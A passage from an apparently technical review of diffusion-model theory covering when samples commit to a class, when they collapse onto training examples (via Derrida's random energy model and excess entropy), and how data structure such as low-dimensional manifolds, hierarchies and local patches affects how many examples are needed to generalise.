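In this analysis, the dimension d goes to infinity while the number of training examples n stays fixed. The model still generates two clusters instead of copying its training data. Its single hidden unit has nearly the same form as the exact score and is too simple to store the examples. The squared distance between a generated and a true cluster centre, divided by d, falls as 1/n. The best possible estimator, given everything about the data distribution except v, has an error of σ²/(n + σ²), which falls at the same rate. Each example measures every coordinate of v once with an error of σ, so averaging n examples leaves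 an error of σ/√n per coordinate, whatever the value of d. Simulations with d = 50,000 and at most a few dozen examples agreed with the formulas.

An error of 1/n per coordinate is still a large error overall. With σ = 1, n = 64 and d = 50,000, even the best estimator puts the centre about 28 standard deviations from the true one. As with Gaussian data, a small error per coordinate does not make the total variation distance small, which would require n to be much larger than d.

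The proportions are trivially correct because changing the sign of x changes the sign of f(x), so the model always splits samples 50:50 between the two clusters. Aranguri and Insulla (2024), in *Phase-Aware Training Schedule Simplifies Learning in Flow-Based Generative Models*, extended the analysis to clusters of unequal weight. Their hidden unit has separate incoming and outgoing weights and an adjustable offset, and they assume unlimited noise draws for each example. They also dilate time, because otherwise the classes separate at r = 1/√d, which tends to zero as d grows, and in that limit the model does not learn the cluster weights.

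With dilated time, the network learns the cluster weights while the classes are separating and the within-cluster variance σ² at lower noise. During separation, the skip connection is zero and the offset converges to the value whose tanh is W₊ − W₋, which does not depend on σ². At lower noise, the skip connection takes the value that σ² requires, and the cluster weights no longer matter. Aranguri and Insulla take d to infinity before n and find an error of order 1/n in the position of a generated sample. The proportions are less accurate because a training set does not contain the clusters in exactly the true proportions. For the 128 examples and true share of 80% used in their simulation, this alone causes a typical error of 3.5 percentage points.

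By the same reasoning, it may help to concentrate training on the noise levels at which the classes separate. Aranguri and Insulla tried this on about 7,400 handwritten digits, 80% of them zeros and 20% ones. To find these noise levels, they added noise to a digit, regenerated it and checked whether it had changed. A U-Net trained equally at all noise levels produced 88.2% zeros, while one that spent half of its training on these levels produced 81.0%. Both models used 1,000 generation steps, far more than they needed, so the difference comes from training, not the sampler. The difference is much too large to be explained by chance among the 18,500 generated digits, although results might also vary between training runs.

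### Sample sizes compared with n ≫ d

Biroli and Mézard estimated that getting the class proportions right in the Curie-Weiss model requires n ≫ d examples, but Aranguri and Insulla do so with a number of examples that does not grow with d. Much of the difference comes from their unlimited noise draws, since even a full linear map needs only n ≫ 1 and nk ≫ d when trained with k draws per example. Their small network also has little to learn because its form already matches the score of two clusters.

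The number of examples needed also depends on the distance between the clusters. Even when the class of every example is known, the error in the estimated centre has length about σ√(d/n). Relative to the length of v, this is σ√(d/n)/|v|, or about σ/√n if |v| = √d. If |v| stays fixed as d grows, finding the centre takes n ≫ d examples. *A solvable model of learning generative diffusion*, by Cui, Pehlevan and Lu (2025), treats this harder case with n/d fixed.

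| Analysis | Distance between clusters | Noise draws per example | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biroli and Mézard | of order √d | one | n ≫ d for the weights (an estimate) |
| Cui and colleagues | of order √d | one | n ≫ 1 for the centres; the weights are equal by design |
| Aranguri and Insulla | of order √d | unlimited | n ≫ 1 for centres and weights |
| Cui, Pehlevan and Lu | fixed | one | n in proportion to d |

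### How a simple network loses variety

Cui, Pehlevan and Lu allow several hidden units and many more kinds of data, including clusters that vary more in some directions than in others. Training uses each example once. In the limit of large d, a few equations describe how the network changes during training and what it generates at each stage. For two round clusters, the generated distribution gradually takes on the right shape.

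It does worse on data with the covariance of handwritten sevens. A network with two hidden units first splits the samples into two groups along the strongest direction and later stretches each group along the next strongest. The horizontal bar that some people draw through a seven appears only at this later stage. But the samples vary far less than the data, even after long training. Cui, Pehlevan and Lu compare this to mode collapse, although that term usually refers to a generator that leaves out whole groups of its training data, and here the groups are present but vary too little.

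They trace the loss to the skip connection, a single number applied to every direction. When the input is half noise and half data, the best linear guess along a direction of variance λ multiplies the input by 2λ/(1 + λ). During training, the skip connection converges to the multiplier for the average variance. In images, a few directions have large variances and most have very small ones, so the average is small. If it is 0.1, the skip connection converges to 0.18, while the best multiplier for a direction of variance 10 is 1.82. The hidden units correct some of this mismatch, but only in as many directions as there are units.

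Retraining the model on its own output makes the problem worse. In their example, the second generation has even less variance and no recognisable structure. They suggest fixing the skip connection at a larger value instead of training it. A U-Net can treat different directions differently, so this cause need not affect the networks people use in practice.

### Coupled data types and rotating noise

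In the noising process so far, the signal decays at the same rate in every direction. Two papers from February 2026 change this and thereby move the speciation time. Lu and Tang (2026), in *Steering Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models by Breaking Detailed Balance*, derive a criterion for any linear process. It compares the accumulated noise with what remains of the difference between the classes, and speciation occurs when the two are equal along some direction. If the classes differ along a direction that decays independently of the others at rate γ, this gives

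t_S = log(1 + Λγ)/(2γ),

where Λ counts only the variance between classes. At γ = 1 and large Λ this is ½ log Λ again. Slow decay keeps the classes visible for longer. With Λ = 100, the speciation time is 2.3 for γ = 1 and 12 for γ = 0.1.

Different rates arise naturally when a model generates two types of data together, such as sound and video. Albrychiewicz, Franco Valiente and Chen (2026), in *Dynamical Regimes of Multimodal Diffusion Models*, represent the two types as vectors X and Y that influence each other with strength g during noising. If each alone would decay at rate 1, the sum X + Y decays at rate 1 − g and the difference X − Y at rate 1 + g. With Λ = 100 and g = 0.2, Lu and Tang's formula gives a speciation time of 2.75 for the sum and 2.00 for the difference. Generation therefore settles what X and Y have in common before it settles how they differ. Albrychiewicz and colleagues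 call the interval between the two times the synchronisation gap, and suggest that it could explain why generated sound and pictures sometimes fail to match.

In their plots, strong coupling can reverse the order. But the plots divide the squared separation of the classes by d, so the classes are hardly further apart than they are wide. Their condition gives no reversal for distant classes, because the speciation time of the sum keeps rising as g grows. They also repeated the cloning test with pairs of handwritten digits and found a gap that appeared when the digits were coupled and changed with the coupling strength. The experiment used an ordinary digit model and introduced the coupling through correlated noise, so it did not involve two different types of data.

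Influence can also go in only one direction, as when a caption guides an image. If the caption has no information about the class, stronger coupling only adds to the noise in the image, and the image commits to a class later in generation.

Lu and Tang instead add a rotation to the noising process. The rotation leaves the final noise distribution unchanged but moves the signal from directions where it decays slowly to ones where it decays fast, so the difference between the classes disappears sooner and t_S falls. In simulations of Gaussian clusters, a simple rotation lowered t_S more than rotations designed for the fastest possible decay at long times, because speciation happens early in the noising process. They measured the gain in diffusion time, not in the number of steps, and a fast rotation may require shorter steps. Lu and Tang argue that the rotation does not affect the collapse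 time, below which the empirical score pulls a sample towards a single training example, because that time depends on how fast the noising process contracts volumes, which a rotation does not change.

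## When generation begins to copy a training example (2024 to 2026)

A sampler that uses the exact empirical score always ends on a training example, but for much of the run it behaves as though it were using the true score. Biroli and colleagues showed that the switch between these two behaviours is abrupt when both the dimension d and the number of examples n are large. Above the collapse time t_C, the noised training set is practically indistinguishable from the noised true distribution, while below it the score pulls each sample towards one particular training example. They calculated t_C with the random energy model, which physicists have used since 1980 to study how a liquid freezes into a glass.

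### Derrida's random energy model

A glass is a solid whose atoms are stuck in one of a vast number of disordered arrangements. Derrida's model keeps little more than that. It has 2^M configurations, and each has an independent random energy from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and variance M/2. Low energies are rare. The expected number of configurations with energy close to −eM is about

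exp[M(log 2 − e²)],

which is enormous for e below √(log 2) ≈ 0.83 and practically zero above it. The lowest energy in the system is therefore about −0.83M.

At temperature T each configuration has weight e^(−E/T), so the group at energy −eM has total weight exp[M(log 2 − e² + e/T)]. The exponent is largest at e = 1/(2T), so as the system cools, the dominant group moves to lower energies and has fewer members. At T_c = 1/(2√(log 2)) ≈ 0.60 it reaches the lowest available energy. Below T_c a few configurations have nearly all the probability, and further cooling cannot move the dominant group any lower. Physicists call this freezing, or condensation.

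The sum of the squared weights is the probability that two independent draws give the same configuration, so it is larger when fewer configurations hold most of the probability. Ambrogioni explains that, for large M, its average is zero above T_c and 1 − T/T_c below. At 0.9 T_c the average is 0.1, as if ten configurations shared the probability equally, and at 0.5 T_c it is 0.5.

### Training examples as energy levels

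Consider a noised training example x = e^(−t) a₁ + √Δ z. Samples generated with the exact empirical score have the same distribution as such points, so each of them has a source a₁ in this sense. The density of the noised training set at x is proportional to Z₁ + Z_rest, where

Z₁ = exp(−‖x − e^(−t) a₁‖²/2Δ) = exp(−‖z‖²/2),

Z_rest = Σ exp(−‖x − e^(−t) aⱼ‖²/2Δ), summed over the other n − 1 examples.

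Since ‖z‖² is close to d, Z₁ is about e^(−d/2) at every noise level. In Z_rest, each example acts as an energy level with energy ‖x − e^(−t) aⱼ‖²/2Δ, at temperature 1. Treating Δ as the temperature, as before, gives the same weights. The examples are drawn independently from the data distribution, so for a given x their energies are independent too, as in Derrida's model. Albrychiewicz and colleagues make the same assumption when they extend the calculation to pairs of data types such as sound and video.

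For Gaussian data with mean zero and variance σ² in every direction, each coordinate of x has variance Γ = σ² e^(−2t) + Δ. Averaging one term of Z_rest over aⱼ gives (Δ/Γ)^(d/2) exp(−‖x‖²/2Γ), and ‖x‖² is close to dΓ. The factor e^(−d/2) therefore cancels in the ratio:

Z_rest/Z₁ ≈ n (Δ/Γ)^(d/2).

An average of exponentials can mislead, because a few exceptional training sets may account for most of it. The random energy model shows when to trust it. Almost all of the average comes from examples whose squared distance from x is about dΔ, which is also the distance of the source. The expected number of such examples is about n(Δ/Γ)^(d/2), up to factors that do not matter when d is large. While this number is large, the average is accurate. Once it falls below one, a typical training set has no other example that close, and the remaining levels freeze. The nearest of them is now farther from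 x than the source is, so Z₁ outweighs all the rest. (The appendix to the paper prints the time conditions for the two phases the wrong way round. The frozen phase is t < t_C, as the main text says.)

With d = 100, σ = 1 and n = 20,000, the formula gives:

| Diffusion time t | Z_rest/Z₁ | Weight of the source |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7,900 | 0.0001 |
| 1 | 14 | 0.07 |
| 0.86 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.014 | 0.99 |
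| 0.5 | 0.000002 | 1.00 |

These values assume ‖x‖ and ‖z‖ exactly equal their typical values. At d = 100 the lengths vary enough that most samples cross over between t ≈ 0.66 and t ≈ 1.05. As d grows with (log n)/d fixed, this spread shrinks as 1/√d, and the collapse becomes a sharp transition in the limit.

Biroli and colleagues did the full calculation for two Gaussian clusters. Examples from the other cluster are too far away to contribute significantly, so t_C is the same as for one cluster. In this limit t_C stays of order one while the speciation time grows as ½ log d, so a sample's class is determined well before the example it copies.

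A point that did not come from the training set has no source example, so only Z_rest matters. The levels in Z_rest freeze at the same t_C, but several examples share the weight at first. Ambrogioni considers this case and therefore treats condensation as the beginning of memorisation, with a single example selected only later.

The same comparison shows why duplicated images are easier to copy. If the source appears k times in the training set, Z₁ is k times as large. For k = 100 in the example above, the collapse happens at t ≈ 1.15 instead of 0.86.

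### Noise balls and excess entropy

Biroli and colleagues also derive the collapse time from volumes. In high dimensions, almost all noised versions of an example a lie close to the surface of a ball of radius √(dΔ) around e^(−t) a. At small t the n balls are separate and together fill very little of the region where noised data from the true distribution would lie. The balls grow with t, and at t_C their total volume equals that of the region. Beyond t_C they overlap so much that the examples can no longer be told apart.

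When σ = 1 and d = 100, the region is a ball of radius 10 at every t. At the collapse time for 20,000 examples, each noise ball has a radius of 9.06. This is only 9% smaller than the region's radius, but the region's volume is (10/9.06)^100, or about 20,000, times that of a noise ball. At t = 0.01 the noise balls have a radius of 1.4, and filling the region would take about 10^85 of them.

For other distributions, entropy replaces the radius. A distribution in d dimensions with entropy s per variable occupies a typical volume of e^(ds). Write s(t) for the entropy per variable of the noised data. If the n balls do not overlap, the noised training set has the entropy

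s_sep(t) = (log n)/d + ½ + ½ log(2πΔ).

The excess entropy is f(t) = s_sep(t) − s(t). At large t both the noised data and each noise ball are standard Gaussians, so f = (log n)/d. As t goes to zero, log Δ goes to minus infinity, and f does too if the data have a density. The collapse time is where f crosses zero:

s(t_C) = s_sep(t_C).

For Gaussian data s(t) = ½ + ½ log(2πΓ), and the criterion becomes (log n)/d = ½ log(Γ/Δ), or

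n^(2/d) = 1 + σ² e^(−2t)/Δ = 1 + σ²/(e^(2t) − 1).

Solving for t gives

t_C = ½ log(1 + σ²/(n^(2/d) − 1)).

With d = 100, σ = 1 and n = 20,000, n^(2/d) is 1.219 and t_C is 0.86. Lowering t_C to 0.01 would require n^(2/d) = 50.5, and therefore n = 50.5^50 ≈ 10^85.

The volume argument also explains why the rotations that Lu and Tang add to the noising process do not affect the collapse time.

For real data nobody knows s(t), so Biroli and colleagues estimate it from the noised training set. They add noise to training examples and average the logarithm of the n-bump density over the resulting points. The excess entropy computed this way, multiplied by d, is the average entropy of the weights wᵢ in the empirical score, −Σ wᵢ log wᵢ. This entropy equals log n when all examples have equal weight and zero when one example has all the weight. The estimated excess entropy therefore levels off at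 zero below t_C, where the true f would be negative.

With finite data, it only approaches zero, so reading off t_C requires some tolerance. Biroli and colleagues tested the estimate on 20,000 examples from Gaussian clusters in several dimensions, using 250,000 noised points, and it closely followed the exact formula.

Biroli and colleagues argued for the general criterion at the level of rigour usual in theoretical physics. Hunt, Kamb and Ganguli (2026), in *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models*, prove a version of it for a wide range of distributions. They compare log n with the mutual information I between a clean data point and its noised version, which measures how much the noised point reveals about the clean one. For a fresh data point the average entropy of the weights is log n − I as long as this is positive, and zero otherwise.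 The transition is therefore at

log n = I.

This is the excess-entropy criterion in another form, because I equals d times the difference between s(t) and the entropy per variable of the noise alone. The proof again uses the random energy model, with corrections of relative order (log log n)/(log n). This ratio is 0.23 at n = 20,000, so the theorem guarantees a sharp boundary only for far larger training sets.

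### Collapse in networks trained on images

Biroli and colleagues looked for the collapse in real models by training the same type of U-Net as before on very small sets of images.

| Dataset | Values per image d | Training images n | (log n)/d |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 16 × 16 pixels | 768 | 2,000 | 0.010 |
| ImageNet, 32 × 32 pixels | 3,072 | 2,000 | 0.0025 |
| LSUN, 64 × 64 pixels | 12,288 | 200 | 0.0004 |

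They measured the collapse time in two ways. The first was the cloning test again, in which they copied a partly generated sample at time t, finished each copy with independent noise and checked whether both ended on the same training image. The probability that both do goes from zero at large t to one at small t. The second was to record, at every step, which shrunken training image e^(−t) aᵢ was nearest to the sample. The nearest image changes constantly early in generation and then stays the same. The time of the last change gives a collapse time for each run, which they averaged over runs (4,000 for LSUN).

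The two measurements agreed well. In all three datasets, about 60% of the pairs cloned at the average time of the last change ended on the same image. The excess entropy, estimated from 400,000 noised training images, also reached zero near this time. Biroli and colleagues compare the curves by eye and do not quantify the remaining differences.

The agreement mainly shows that the networks had learned something close to the empirical score. The entropy estimate depends only on the training images and the noise, not on a network. If the score were exact, the cloning probability would also follow from the weights. A sample at x would end on example i with probability wᵢ, so two clones would end on the same example with probability Σ wᵢ², which is also the quantity that detects freezing in Derrida's model. The experiment shows that a trained U-Net settles on a training image at about the noise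 level that these weights predict.

Biroli and colleagues could not run the test on larger training sets, because the collapse then disappears. Their explanation is that the network cannot represent the empirical score for many images at once, since at small t this score changes very rapidly between one training image and the next. When they trained the network on 200 LSUN images, it returned near-exact copies of them, but when they trained it on 40,000, it generated new images.

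Limited capacity may not be the only reason. Both LSUN models were trained for 350,000 steps with 64 images per step, which amounts to 112,000 passes through the small set but only 560 through the large one. The model with 40,000 images may have had too little training to copy them.

The experiments also provide little evidence about how t_C depends on n. They use only one small training set per dataset, and (log n)/d is at most 0.01, whereas the theory describes the limit in which this ratio stays fixed as d grows. The evidence for exponential growth comes from the calculations and the simulations with Gaussian clusters.

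### What the exponential requirement applies to

The figure of 10^85 examples applies to the exact empirical score. Even that many examples would only delay the collapse, since for Gaussian data t_C is above zero for every finite n. Stopping the sampler just before the collapse does not help either, because the sample is still very noisy. With 20,000 examples in 100 dimensions, a sample at t = 0.86 is the clean data point multiplied by 0.42, plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.91.

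The formula for t_C also assumes that the data vary equally in all d directions. For 50,000 images the size of those in CIFAR-10 (3,072 values each), it gives t_C ≈ 2.5 at σ = 1. Horses and cars in that dataset separate only at t ≈ 1.4, so the training image a sample copies would be determined before whether it shows a horse or a car. Real images vary strongly in only a few directions, which reduces the mutual information, so the collapse can happen later. *Losing dimensions* (2024) adapts the random energy model to data that lie near a low-dimensional surface.

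This requirement does not settle when trained networks begin to copy. The network trained on 40,000 LSUN images did not copy, although its training set was far from exponentially large in 12,288 dimensions, so its score must have differed from the empirical one in a way that prevented copying. Biroli and colleagues attribute the difference to regularisation. They propose applying the volume argument to such a model by replacing the true s(t) with the entropy of the distribution the model has learned, but they do not carry out the calculation.

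Hunt and colleagues calculate what happens when each pixel's estimate uses only a patch of the noised image around it, but is otherwise the exact average over the training set. The transition is still at log n = I, but I is now only the information in the patch. If each estimate in the 100-dimensional Gaussian example used just 25 coordinates, delaying the collapse to t = 0.01 would take about 10^21 examples instead of 10^85. That is still impractical, so the patch has to shrink as the noise falls. Even after the collapse, when each pixel may rely on a single training image, different pixels can rely on different images, so the result need not be a copy of any of them.

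There is some evidence that real networks go through a similar stage. Hunt and colleagues trained U-Nets and transformers on four standard image datasets and compared their outputs with the patch model's, starting from the same noise. The agreement was closest after about 10 to 30 passes through the data, when the patch model explained around 90% of the variation in pixel values, and then slowly declined. The patch model thus describes networks early in training, while the unrestricted empirical score describes those that Biroli and colleagues trained for thousands of passes on a small set.

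### Collapse when noise flips spins

In 2026, Takahashi and colleagues extended the theory to discrete diffusion, using the same two classes of spins as for speciation, with means m and −m. When a fraction ρ of the signal remains, a noised spin still has its clean value with probability (1 + ρ)/2.

The criterion again compares the entropy of the noised data with that of n separate clouds, one around each training example. What changes is the entropy of a cloud. Write B(q) = −q log q − (1 − q) log(1 − q) for the entropy of a spin that points up with probability q. A cloud then has an entropy of B((1 + ρ)/2) per spin, and the collapse occurs when

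(log n)/d = B((1 + mρ)/2) − B((1 + ρ)/2).

The first term on the right is the entropy per spin of the noised data within a class. Takahashi and colleagues use the random energy model to derive a longer form of the condition, with two KL divergences, which simplifies to this one.

For the Curie-Weiss magnet with d = 10,000 spins, m ≈ 0.859 and 20,000 training examples, the collapse comes at ρ ≈ 0.087, when about 46% of the spins still differ from the configuration that the sample will copy. The choice between the two magnetised states comes earlier in generation, at ρ ≈ 0.012 for equal weights.

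The main difference from real-valued data appears at the end of the run. At t = 0 there is no noise, ρ = 1 and the entropy of a cloud is zero, whereas the entropy of a shrinking Gaussian ball goes to minus infinity. A finite number of examples is therefore enough to avoid the collapse completely:

n > exp[d B((1 + m)/2)].

For the magnet this is about 10^1,100 examples, which is roughly the number of typical configurations in one magnetised state. As Takahashi and colleagues stress, this number is still exponential in d. A training set much larger than this contains nearly all the typical configurations. The sampler still returns only training examples, but there are so many that its output looks like fresh data, and most fresh data would also match a training example. In the extreme case m = 1, each class has a single configuration, so copying it is the same as generating it correctly.

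Takahashi and colleagues checked the formula against the entropy criterion for d = 10,000 and (log n)/d = 0.5, and the two gave nearly the same time. These values correspond to e^5,000 training examples, far more than any real training set could contain. In simulations with (log n)/d = 0.01, the entropy estimated from actual examples approached the theoretical curve as d increased.

To test this on real data, they first considered handwritten digits, but found the collapse hard to observe there, which they attributed to strong correlations. They then turned to MovieLens, a collection of film ratings in which 1,128 tags such as "romantic" describe each film. They set each tag to present or absent and formed three groups of 1,000 films by genre. The excess entropy fluctuated so much from step to step that they averaged it over 50 steps and took the collapse time as the point where the average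 came within 0.01 of zero. At that time, the probability that two clones end on the same film was nearly equal in the three groups.

This is weaker evidence for the criterion than the image experiments, because Takahashi and colleagues computed both the entropy and the cloning probability from the exact weights and did not generate films with a trained network. They also treated the tags as uncorrelated because tag order has no meaning, but tags such as "romantic" and "love story" would be correlated in any order.

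## Which property of the data sets the required sample size (2024 to 2026)

If the 6,400 pixels of an 80 × 80 image varied independently, delaying the collapse of the empirical score to t = 0.01 would take about 10^5,450 training images. Real networks need far fewer. In *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* (2023, published 2024), Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues trained two networks on non-overlapping sets of 100,000 face photographs, and the two generated nearly the same new faces. Later work has tried to explain the difference by a property of photographs. They may lie near a low-dimensional surface, consist of parts arranged in a hierarchy, or allow each pixel to be denoised from its neighbourhood alone.

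### Two networks trained on separate halves

Kadkhodaie and colleagues used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. They removed near-duplicates, drew two separate subsets of equal size and trained a U-Net with 7.6 million parameters on each for 1,000 passes through the data. Then they generated images with both networks, starting from the same noise.

| Images in each subset | What the two networks generated |
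|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Near-exact copies, each from the network's own subset |
| 1,000 | Images close to a training example, distorted in places |
| 100,000 | Nearly identical new images |

At 100,000 images the networks also denoised new photographs as well as their training photographs at every noise level, so they were no longer overfitting. Bertrand and Massias's tutorial gives a figure of about 10,000 images, which is between the last two sizes in the table. The number depends on the images and the network. For bedrooms at 32 × 32 pixels and a network with 700,000 parameters, two sets of 20,000 images were enough.

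Larger images require more training images, but not in proportion to their size. In a comparison of four image sizes, going from 80 × 80 to 160 × 160 pixels required far fewer additional training images than going from 40 × 40 to 80 × 80. The networks also grew about fourfold with each step, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of image size.

From some starting noise, the networks followed the same path until about halfway through generation and then diverged towards different faces. This would be expected if a sample settles into one of several outcomes within a short interval, because a small difference between two scores during that interval can decide the outcome.

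Two networks can agree and both be wrong, so Kadkhodaie and colleagues also used artificial images for which it is known how fast the best possible denoiser's error falls as the noise decreases. These images have smooth regions separated by smooth edges. If α measures the smoothness and σ is the standard deviation of the noise, the best squared error falls as σ^(2α/(α+1)). Networks trained on 100,000 such images matched this rate closely.

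Kadkhodaie and colleagues' explanation concerns the network more than the data. Near a given noisy image, the U-Net acts like a matrix that keeps some patterns and suppresses the rest. The patterns it keeps are waves that run along the image's contours or fill its smooth regions, and a few of them are enough to describe a face. They argue that such networks favour these patterns whatever the data, and that the patterns happen to suit photographs.

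### Data near a low-dimensional surface

Achilli, Ambrogioni and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Diffusion under the Manifold Hypothesis*, asked how far low dimension alone can delay the collapse. They used the hidden-manifold model, which builds each data point from d* hidden numbers:

a = φ(F z/√d*).

Here z is a vector with d* independent standard Gaussian entries, F is a random d × d* matrix that is the same for every data point, and φ acts on each coordinate separately. The data lie on a d*-dimensional surface, which is flat if φ leaves its input unchanged and curved if φ is an S-shaped function such as tanh.

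The collapse time for the flat surface follows from the condition log n = I, with I again the mutual information between clean and noised data. Suppose that noising adds variance T to every coordinate without shrinking the data. A direction along which the data have variance λ then contributes ½ log(1 + λ/T) to I, and a direction without variance contributes nothing. If the coordinates have variance 1 on average and the d* directions of the surface share the total equally, each has variance d/d*. Hence

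log n = (d*/2) log(1 + d/(d*T)),

and the collapse occurs at the noise variance

T_C = (d/d*) / (n^(2/d*) − 1).

Achilli and colleagues reach this formula through the random energy model. For d* = d it is the earlier result for Gaussian data. Otherwise d* replaces d in the exponent, and d remains only as a factor in front. For d = 100 the formula gives the following values, which are rough when d* is small because the theory assumes many dimensions:

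| Intrinsic dimension d* | T_C with 20,000 examples | Examples needed for T_C = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.6 | 10^85 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 3 × 10^13 |
| 5 | 0.39 | 3 × 10^7 |
| 2 | 0.0025 | 2,500 |

For curved surfaces, the analysis uses the replica method, a technique from the physics of disordered materials for averaging the logarithm of a random sum. It gives equations that must be solved numerically. With tanh as the nonlinearity, the collapse time still depends mainly on (log n)/d*, so curvature does not bring back the exponential dependence on d.

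This large saving cannot explain the experiment with faces if the network uses the empirical score. For 6,400 pixels, reaching T_C = 0.02 takes about 160,000 examples at d* = 2 and more than 30 million at d* = 3. Faces differ in many more than three ways, so they would require even more examples. Hunt and colleagues also cite several experiments in which the empirical score failed to generalise on realistic images.

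Training points begin to attract samples before the collapse. Achilli and colleagues calculate an onset time at which a sample placed exactly on a training point would stay there. With d = 100, d* = 10 and 20,000 examples, the onset is at T ≈ 3.9 and the collapse is at T_C ≈ 1.6. Between these times, training points attract only samples that are unusually close to them. The region of attraction grows as the noise falls, until at T_C it reaches as far as the noise normally moves a sample.

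They also find that the blurred training set best matches the clean data, in KL divergence, when one stops at a noise level below T_C, where each sample already belongs to a single training example. Stopping earlier leaves too much blur. A model can therefore score well on this measure while copying training examples, as in the counterexample by Li and colleagues.

### The order in which variation disappears

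Real data vary more along some directions of the surface than along others. According to *Losing dimensions*, a model's samples can gradually stop varying along these directions, one at a time, as training data become scarce. The most prominent features stop varying first and the finer details later, until the samples are nearly exact copies of the training data.

The volume argument for the collapse suggests a reason. Covering a direction of variance λ with bumps of variance T takes about √(1 + λ/T) positions. At T = 0.1, this is 10 positions for a direction of variance 10, but only 1.4 for a direction of variance 0.1. A small training set therefore leaves gaps along the broad directions first. This is consistent with the finding that a linear denoiser learns strong directions from the fewest examples, because a few examples can reveal a direction without covering the range of values along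 it.

Finding the surface the data lie on generally takes far fewer examples than filling it. Any d* points on a flat surface of dimension d* through the origin determine it, provided they do not all lie on a lower-dimensional flat surface through the origin. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites a 2024 result in which the number of examples needed for a model to shift from copying to generalising grows only in proportion to the intrinsic dimension. The exponential requirement applies to a different learner, a model that fits the empirical score exactly.

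Shen, Hsieh and He make a related distinction for curved surfaces in *Manifold Generalization Provably Proceeds Memorization in Diffusion Models*. They prove that a coarse score, which ignores fine detail, can learn a distribution with the same geometry as the data at a rate close to 1/n, though its samples may occur with the wrong frequencies. The worst-case rate for learning the full distribution is n^(−1/d*). Ignoring constants, an error of 0.1 at d* = 10 takes 10 examples at the faster rate and 10^10 at the slower one.

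### Associative memory and spurious states

Some networks, partway between copying and generalising, generate the same new images again and again. Pham, Raya and colleagues (2025) explain these images in *Memorization to Generalization* by analogy with associative memory. A Hopfield network, the classic model of this, stores patterns as low points of an energy landscape and recalls one by moving downhill from a damaged version of it. If it has to store too many patterns, low points appear that match none of them, which physicists call spurious states.

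A modern version, the dense associative memory, has the energy

E(x) = −(1/β) log Σᵢ exp(−β‖x − aᵢ‖²).

With β = 1/(2T), this is twice the free energy whose gradient gives the empirical score. The training examples are the stored patterns, and the noise variance is the temperature. For two patterns at +1 and −1, the energy has a single minimum at 0 when T is above 1. This minimum is a spurious state because it corresponds to neither pattern.

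In the exact energy, however, the spurious state disappears as the noise falls, and every run still ends on a training example. So a finished image can be a spurious state only if the network has not learned the exact energy. Pham and colleagues acknowledge that their theory describes the exact case and that they rely on experiments to extend it to real networks.

For these experiments they trained diffusion models on growing subsets of four image collections and searched the results for duplicates. They class a generated image as follows:

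- **Memorised:** it has duplicates in the training set and among the generated images.
- **Spurious:** it has duplicates among the generated images only.
- **Generalised:** it has no duplicates in either.

As the training set grew, memorised images became rarer and generalised ones more common, while the share of spurious images peaked at intermediate sizes. One network trained on pictures of clothing repeatedly generated a shirt with a single sleeve, although its training set had no such shirt. When Pham and colleagues perturbed the images, memorised ones attracted samples from the largest region, spurious ones from a smaller region, and generalised ones from almost no region at all.

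The same sequence appeared in an experiment with points on a circle. A model trained on 2 points returned those points. With 9 points, it also generated clusters at places on the circle with no training points, and with 1,000 it covered the circle evenly.

The classification depends on how many images one generates, because an image without a duplicate among 1,000 samples may have one among a million. Spurious states also need not be blends of training images. Kadkhodaie and colleagues found that a network trained on 100 photographs produced blends of patches from different bedrooms, but they did not check whether the same blend recurred. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) argues that copying and generalising both result from the formation of regions of attraction, and that one model can do both at once. The analogy explains the order of the stages but gives no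 formula for the number of examples at which a given network passes from one to the next.

### Data built from a hierarchy of parts

A face contains eyes, and an eye contains a pupil and lashes. Favero, Sclocchi and colleagues represent this nested structure with a grammar in *How compositional generalization and creativity improve as diffusion models are trained* (2025). A symbol at the top of a tree is replaced by a short string of symbols according to one of several rules. Each new symbol is then replaced in the same way, down to the bottom row of the tree, which is the data point.

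Such a grammar can produce an enormous variety of data from few rules. Suppose it has 8 symbols at each of 5 levels, and each symbol has 4 rules that turn it into a pair. The bottom row then has 32 symbols. The grammar has 160 rules and about 4 × 10^19 valid rows, though only about one in two billion random rows is valid. A model that returns its training examples would need about 10^19 of them before its output looked like fresh data, whereas a model that has learned the 160 rules can generate every valid row.

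A network can find the rules because pairs that come from the same symbol are interchangeable and therefore appear in the same surroundings. It can group such pairs, treat each group as one symbol and repeat the process a level higher. At higher levels, the relevant surroundings are wider and the statistical link to them is weaker, so learning takes more examples. Favero and colleagues find that the number of examples needed grows as a power of the size of the surroundings rather than exponentially.

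With a medium-sized training set, the model therefore learns the lower levels but not the upper ones, and its output is coherent only over short distances. In the experiments with text and images, this distance grew with the number of examples and with training time. Nobody knows the grammar of photographs, so the theory predicts this trend but not how many images the model needs to learn a particular level.

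### Denoising each pixel from a patch

The patch models of the previous section, also called local score models, do not need a grammar or a surface. Kamb and Ganguli introduced them shortly before their work with Hunt. With Ω for the patch around pixel j, the estimate of the clean pixel is

âⱼ = Σᵢ wᵢ aᵢⱼ, with wᵢ proportional to exp(−‖x_Ω − e^(−t) aᵢ,Ω‖²/2Δ),

where x_Ω and aᵢ,Ω are the parts of the noised image and of training image i inside the patch. Suppose that there are two training images and that the pixels in the left and right halves use only their own half. The left half may then end as a copy of one image and the right half as a copy of the other. Of the four possible results, two are new. With many small patches, the number of combinations is enormous.

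Hunt and colleagues ask how large a patch can be before its weights settle on a single training image. One part of the answer follows from Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory. Pick one of n training images at random, add noise, and let an observer who sees only the patch guess which image it was. Let p be the probability of a wrong guess. The observer's remaining uncertainty has two parts. Whether the guess is right has an entropy H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p). If it is wrong, there are n − 1 other possibilities, with an entropy of at most log(n − 1). Before seeing the patch, the uncertainty was log n. If the patch supplies information I_train, then

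log n − I_train ≤ H(p) + p log(n − 1).

When p goes to zero, the right-hand side vanishes, so I_train must reach log n. Averaged over training sets, I_train is at most I, the mutual information between the patch and a fresh image from the true distribution, because averaging densities can only increase their entropy. Memorisation in this sense therefore requires

I ≥ log n.

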